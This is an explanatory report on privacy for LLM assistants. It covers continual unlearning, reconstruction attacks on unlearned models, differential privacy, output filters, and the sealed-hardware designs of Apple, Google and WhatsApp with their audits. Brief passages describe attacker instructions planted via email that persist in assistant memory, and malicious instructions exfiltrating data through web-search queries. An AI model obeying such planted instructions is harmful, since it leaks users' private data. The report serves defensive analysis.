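A provider that keeps updating its model will also keep receiving deletion requests. Xu and colleagues note that repeatedly applying ordinary unlearning methods severely damages the model. Each removal can also undo earlier ones, as can learning new material.

Checking whether old removals still hold after each new one would require data that the provider has promised to delete. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) treats this as a central constraint and limits each change to the model to directions that should interfere less with earlier removals. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that providers will collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. This saves money, but a user who asks just after one round has to wait for the next.

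Mathematical guarantees of unlearning depend on assumptions that continual use may violate. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) certifies each deletion request at its own level of ε and δ, and a request can cover everything one user contributed. But it assumes that requests don't depend on the models the provider has released. If a user asks for deletion because she saw the chatbot reveal her diagnosis, her request does depend on the released model. CNIL suggests that people supply prompts that make the model reveal their data, which would make such requests common.

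Removing a chat from one model does not change a second model that the provider trained on the first model's answers. Any memorized data in those answers may have passed to the second model. To find every affected model, the provider needs a record of which models were trained on which outputs. It would have to keep this record without also keeping the data the user asked it to delete.

### How removal can expose the removed record

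Someone who compares a model from before and after a deletion can look for phrases whose probability fell. Perfect removal doesn't prevent this, because the difference between the two versions contains traces of the deleted chat even if the retrained model doesn't. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that reconstruct text from unlearned models, cites earlier work on extracting data after exact unlearning.

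Approximate removal can leave clues in the new version of a model, even if an attacker can't compare it with the old one. Tiwary and colleagues point out that an attacker may notice the model behaving oddly when asked about a deleted record. For example, it might refuse to discuss one employee's health while discussing everyone else's.

A provider can reduce the risk by processing many requests at once and combining them with an ordinary update, so that no single change stands out. It should also withdraw the old version, which works only if nobody else has downloaded the weights.

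### When differential privacy makes removal nearly unnecessary

If the provider trained with differential privacy and counted everything a person contributed as one record, the model already resembles one trained without that person's data. Successful unlearning is defined by this same resemblance, so the provider can meet the definition for one person without changing the model, at the ε and δ it used in training. The provider must still delete the person's stored chats and leave them out of later updates.

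The guarantee weakens when many people ask for their data to be removed. For a group of k people, the privacy loss ρ (the zCDP measure from the previous section) grows to k²ρ, just as it does for one person with k separately protected chats. The table assumes a ρ of 0.005 per person, a δ of 10⁻⁶ and Gaussian noise. The last column gives the highest chance that an attacker could detect the group's data in the model at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

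| People in the group | ρ for the group | Epsilon | Highest chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.53 | 0.14% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 4.5 | 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 50 | 103 | Nearly 100% |

These are worst cases. A hundred strangers who asked about unrelated subjects would probably affect the model much less. A hundred members of one patients' group who described the same side effect could come closer to the limit, because differential privacy allows a model to learn what many people have in common. If they all left, the provider would have to retrain the model to be sure of removing what it learned from them together. Each member's contribution would still have the protection in the first row.

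### What filters and refusals are still good for

Suppression stops a product from showing information without removing it from the weights. A provider can filter the output, or instruct or train the model to refuse certain questions. The ICO warns that output filters may not be enough to satisfy people's rights because they don't remove the data from the model. Hu and colleagues say that when a method changes only the prompt or the way the system picks words, anyone with the weights can recover the information immediately.

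Still, suppression is fast. *CURaTE* (2026) describes a system that blocks flagged information as soon as a request arrives, without trying to erase it, with almost no extra processing and no damage to the model's other knowledge. If a chatbot has started telling a user's colleagues about her illness, she needs it to stop today and may reasonably care more about that than about whether the weights still contain the information.

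Filters also help when there is no training record to delete. A model might falsely state that somebody has committed a crime or died, which CNIL gives as examples of harmful errors that people may want to stop. The model may have made up such a claim from general patterns, in which case retraining might not prevent it.

The filter protects the person only while it is running and detects the information in every wording and language. It also needs a description of what to block, so the provider may end up keeping a new record of the diagnosis to suppress it. The filter does not cover copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

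A provider could therefore block the diagnosis at once, delete the chat from its stored data, and leave the chat out when it next trains a model from scratch. A provider that only keeps updating the old model never takes that last step. The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it. If the user deletes her chat during that time, the model never learns from it, so no unlearning is needed.

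## Whether sealed hardware and local storage can keep the provider out

A provider that could never read the user's email chat would have nothing to delete or unlearn. End-to-end encryption protects messages between people this way because only their devices hold the keys. It doesn't work for a cloud assistant, because the model needs readable text to answer. Confidential computing tries to solve this by running the model in a sealed area of the server's hardware, where it can read her text without exposing it to the people who run the server. An assurance that staff can't read the chat is the closest replacement for the old assurance that the model can't remember it.

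### How a phone checks a sealed server

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a design of this kind. In simplified form, it works as follows.

1. The server runs its software in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor blocks access from the rest of the machine, including its administrators.
2. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never sees.
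3. As the software starts, the processor calculates a measurement, which is a short fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the code. Any change to the code produces a different fingerprint.
4. The user's phone connects and sends a random number. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report R:

   R = Sign(measurement, H(public key), random number), where H is a hash.

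5. The phone checks that a genuine chip signed the report, that the random number is the one it sent, and that an outside company's public log lists the software. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
6. Otherwise, the phone encrypts the request so that only the enclave can read it.

Steps 3 to 5, called attestation, establish which software is running, but not whether it protects privacy. If the approved program contained a line that copied every request to a file, its measurement would still match the log. The user therefore depends on experts being able to inspect the software and actually doing so.

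### Apple's promise to keep nothing

When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it promised stateless processing, meaning that its servers would use personal data only to answer the request, hide it from staff even during processing, and keep none of it afterwards. Engineers can't log in to the servers remotely, so they can't come across a user's email by accident while fixing an outage.

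Apple also tries to stop attackers from targeting particular users. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user. The phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, which a load balancer picks without information about who sent the request. An attacker who took over one server would receive a small, arbitrary share of requests and couldn't direct a particular person's requests to it.

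Apple promised to publish every version of the server software within 90 days of adding it to the log. A harmful version could therefore run for some time before outsiders could examine it, although Apple couldn't later remove its log entry without being noticed.

Researchers who tested the service between December 2025 and early March 2026 found that its answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is how a stateless service should behave, but the test couldn't rule out stored copies of requests that never affected later answers.

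### What memory does to that promise

To plan a hike in June around a diagnosis the user mentioned in March, an assistant needs the diagnosis to be stored somewhere. The servers can remain stateless if the user's device stores it and sends it again when needed. Apple keeps conversation history from its Siri app on the user's devices and in end-to-end encrypted iCloud storage. In WhatsApp, according to Meta, the phone resends the conversation with every request. Meta also turns off the cache that could carry intermediate results from one request to the next.

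This keeps the promise, but each request now reveals more. To take invented numbers, suppose an attacker controls servers that receive one in 10,000 requests, and the user sends 2,000 requests a year. The chance that the attacker sees at least one is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The attacker learns very little if that request contains only a question about dinner, but learns about her multiple sclerosis if the phone has attached her health memories so that the assistant can suggest suitable food.

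Google plans to store memory on its servers instead. Its Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for features such as summaries in the Pixel phone's Recorder app, used to erase all context at the end of each task. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the design Google announced in September. Each user's memories stay encrypted in dedicated storage, and only that user's devices hold the keys. When a request requires these memories, the device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave. The enclave decrypts them, answers the request, saves anything new and re-encrypts the memories.

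User-held keys restore much of the privacy that stateless models offered between requests. A thief who copied the storage, or a court that ordered Google to hand it over, would get only unreadable data. Deleting everything could also become more reliable, because if the user destroyed every copy of her key, even forgotten backups would become unreadable, provided the enclaves had not kept a copy of the key. Removing only the diagnosis would be no easier than before, because the software would still have to find every summary that mentions it.

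The keys don't protect the memories while the enclave is using them, because it has to decrypt them first. They also don't distinguish the user's own memories from instructions that an attacker planted through an email, so the enclave would encrypt both and retrieve both in a later session.

As of September, Google was presenting memory that follows users between devices as a possible use of the design, not an available feature. Its other products can handle personal data very differently. For example, Google will target ads using Gmail and Photos data if a user enables its Personal Intelligence feature (Sattelberg, 2026, *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*). Users therefore still need to check whether a particular feature runs on Google's sealed servers.

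| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; also Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud | Google's own AI chips, plus enclaves in ordinary processors | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Memory between sessions | On the user's devices and in encrypted iCloud | Planned: encrypted on Google's servers, with keys on the user's devices | On the user's phone, which resends the conversation |
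| What outsiders can inspect | Software for every production server | A public record of the server software | Programs, for eligible researchers, but not models or system prompts |

These designs also make it harder to monitor for misuse. Google and Meta can run safety checks inside the sealed system, and Meta hides the amount of traffic to its classifiers so that staff can't infer the results. But a system that keeps no requests can't compare them over time. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with stored records, in some cases encrypted under customer-held keys.

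### What auditors have checked

The most revealing audit is Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a 12-week review that found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The firm explained several of the issues in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

In one case, the server loaded some settings after calculating its measurement. A malicious employee could have used a setting to load code that copied every message, and the phone would still have received the correct measurement. In another, the attestation report didn't include a random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely to pass off an ordinary server as a sealed one. The system also relied on the chip's firmware to report its own security patch level, so outdated firmware could have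 passed as current.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated as low severity or informational. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta had built the system rather than from the idea of sealed hardware, and that other companies would probably make similar mistakes. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on a separate review of WhatsApp's message summaries, according to CyberInsider. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings in that review.

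NCC Group also spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. In its report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system gives users strong protection from malicious insiders, but that data could still reach outsiders if "Google, as a whole organization" decided to allow it. In the version they reviewed, the phone relied on a key held by Google instead of checking the server's attestation itself, and Google's central software controlled which servers could use that key. Google also designs the AI chips, so it could build in a way to copy data out.

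Anderson and colleagues think this last problem is unavoidable for now. Fully homomorphic encryption would, in theory, let a server compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks this technique can handle. Google has since said that phones will be able to verify the server software before they send anything, which would remove one of the two weaknesses.

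The review did not cover the phone apps that send the data or the AMD-based platform beneath some of the enclaves. It also ended ten months before Google announced its memory plan. Pogorelec reports that Google released independent audit results alongside the plan, but no audit can yet have tested the memory in everyday use.

Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) is an Ernst & Young report on Apple's controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. It covers the year to 30 April 2026, before Apple announced in June that it was extending the service to Google's cloud. Apple said then that the new servers would gradually get the full set of protections over the summer. Apple also gives outside researchers some source code and a simulated server to test, and pays rewards for finding serious flaws.

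### Attacks on the hardware

Even perfect software can't keep data private if an attacker can extract the chip's secret keys. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to observe the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. A few weeks earlier, another group had published Battering RAM, which attacked servers with older memory using a device costing about $50. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

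These attacks require someone to open the server and attach equipment, so nobody can carry them out over the internet. But employees of the company that operates the server have the easiest access to it, and confidential computing is supposed to protect the user from them too.

An attacker with a stolen signing key could do damage far beyond one server by signing a false report for a machine with no protection at all. One defence is to accept reports only from known machines. After its audit, Meta began publishing the identities of its authorised servers in an external log. For its servers in Google's cloud, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware, so it can't change old entries without leaving evidence. Apple also requires proof from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough.

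Meta's design also has hardware gaps. Meta acknowledges that its NVIDIA GPUs don't encrypt their memory, and that data travels unencrypted between GPUs when a model needs several of them. To protect data in transit, Meta relies partly on the speed of these connections and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting them. That protection may weaken as interception equipment improves, although newer NVIDIA hardware can encrypt the connections.

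Side-channel attacks can reveal information without reading the protected data directly. For example, an attacker who controls other software on the same machine might infer what an enclave is doing by watching how it uses the processor's shared cache. AMD treats several such attacks as outside the scope of its protection, so the company running the enclave has to defend against them in its software. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone here and also applies its rules on public inspection and staff access to the surrounding software. In Google's system, Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of traffic through the relay might, under particular conditions, reveal who sent a request. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google says that traffic from many users at once hides the pattern.

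### Keeping memory on the user's own device

If an assistant stores its memories and runs its model on the user's phone, the provider never receives her diagnosis, so it can't log the diagnosis, train on it or give it to a court. There is also no central database of everyone's memories to steal. But phones and older laptops can't run the largest models, so many assistants store memories locally and send some of them to a remote model.

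*confidential processing is open to everyone* (jer and extro, 2026) describes Solstone, a small memory product that keeps the user's journal on her device and uses a local model by default. If her computer is too slow, she can pay for a model on sealed hardware in Microsoft's cloud. The journal checks that hardware and its software, then sends what the model needs. In the hiking example, the record about multiple sclerosis would probably leave the device because it is relevant, while unrelated records would stay. The company publishes the source code so that others can rebuild the server software and compare the result, but by October 2026 nobody outside the company had done so.

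Users can also connect Solstone to another provider's model. Any memories included in requests to that model then fall under the provider's rules on logging and training, even though the journal stays on the device.

Local storage makes the device more valuable to a thief. Encryption protects a locked phone well, and Apple says it can't disable or guess an iPhone's passcode. Encryption does much less against a partner or colleague who knows the passcode and could open the assistant and ask about the owner's health.

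Malicious software on the phone is a separate danger. In October 2026, Google introduced a protected vault for Android. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) says the vault should keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the phone's main operating system. The vault can hold a database of memories, and Google plans to run models inside it. An assistant could then search the user's calendar and write a summary without exposing the raw entries to the rest of the phone. But the answer has to leave the vault to appear on the screen, so an attacker who controls the operating system could presumably read it, and might be able to ask further questions in the user's name.

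### What these designs don't limit

Sealed hardware restricts who can observe the model at work, but not what the model writes. An assistant could reveal a user's multiple sclerosis in an email to her manager even if the attestation is valid and the memory is properly encrypted. An assistant running entirely on her phone could make the same mistake.

Tools also send information out of the enclave. When WhatsApp's assistant needs current information, a model in the enclave writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the user each query, and lets people turn web search off. It also limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. But a single prompt can still send out up to 500 characters, and a diagnosis such as "multiple sclerosis" takes only 18. The system prompts tell the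 model to keep private details out of its queries, but outsiders can't inspect those instructions.

Meta's paper says malicious instructions can't expose data to outsiders because features built on the system don't share data with anyone else. This is hard to reconcile with web search, and the paper also cites the risk of such instructions as a reason to limit the number of queries.

Training inside an enclave would keep employees from reading the user's chat, but the model could still memorize it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) made this point about Apple's original promise. The promise can hold when the servers only answer requests, but it would probably fail if Apple also used them to train models on user data, because the weights would retain some of that data. The finished model has to leave the enclave to be useful to other people, and anything it had memorized would leave with it.

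Limiting that leak requires restricting what leaves the enclave. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system for studying how people use AI. Its enclaves keep staff from reading the data that phones upload, and it releases only results with a differential privacy guarantee that covers each user.
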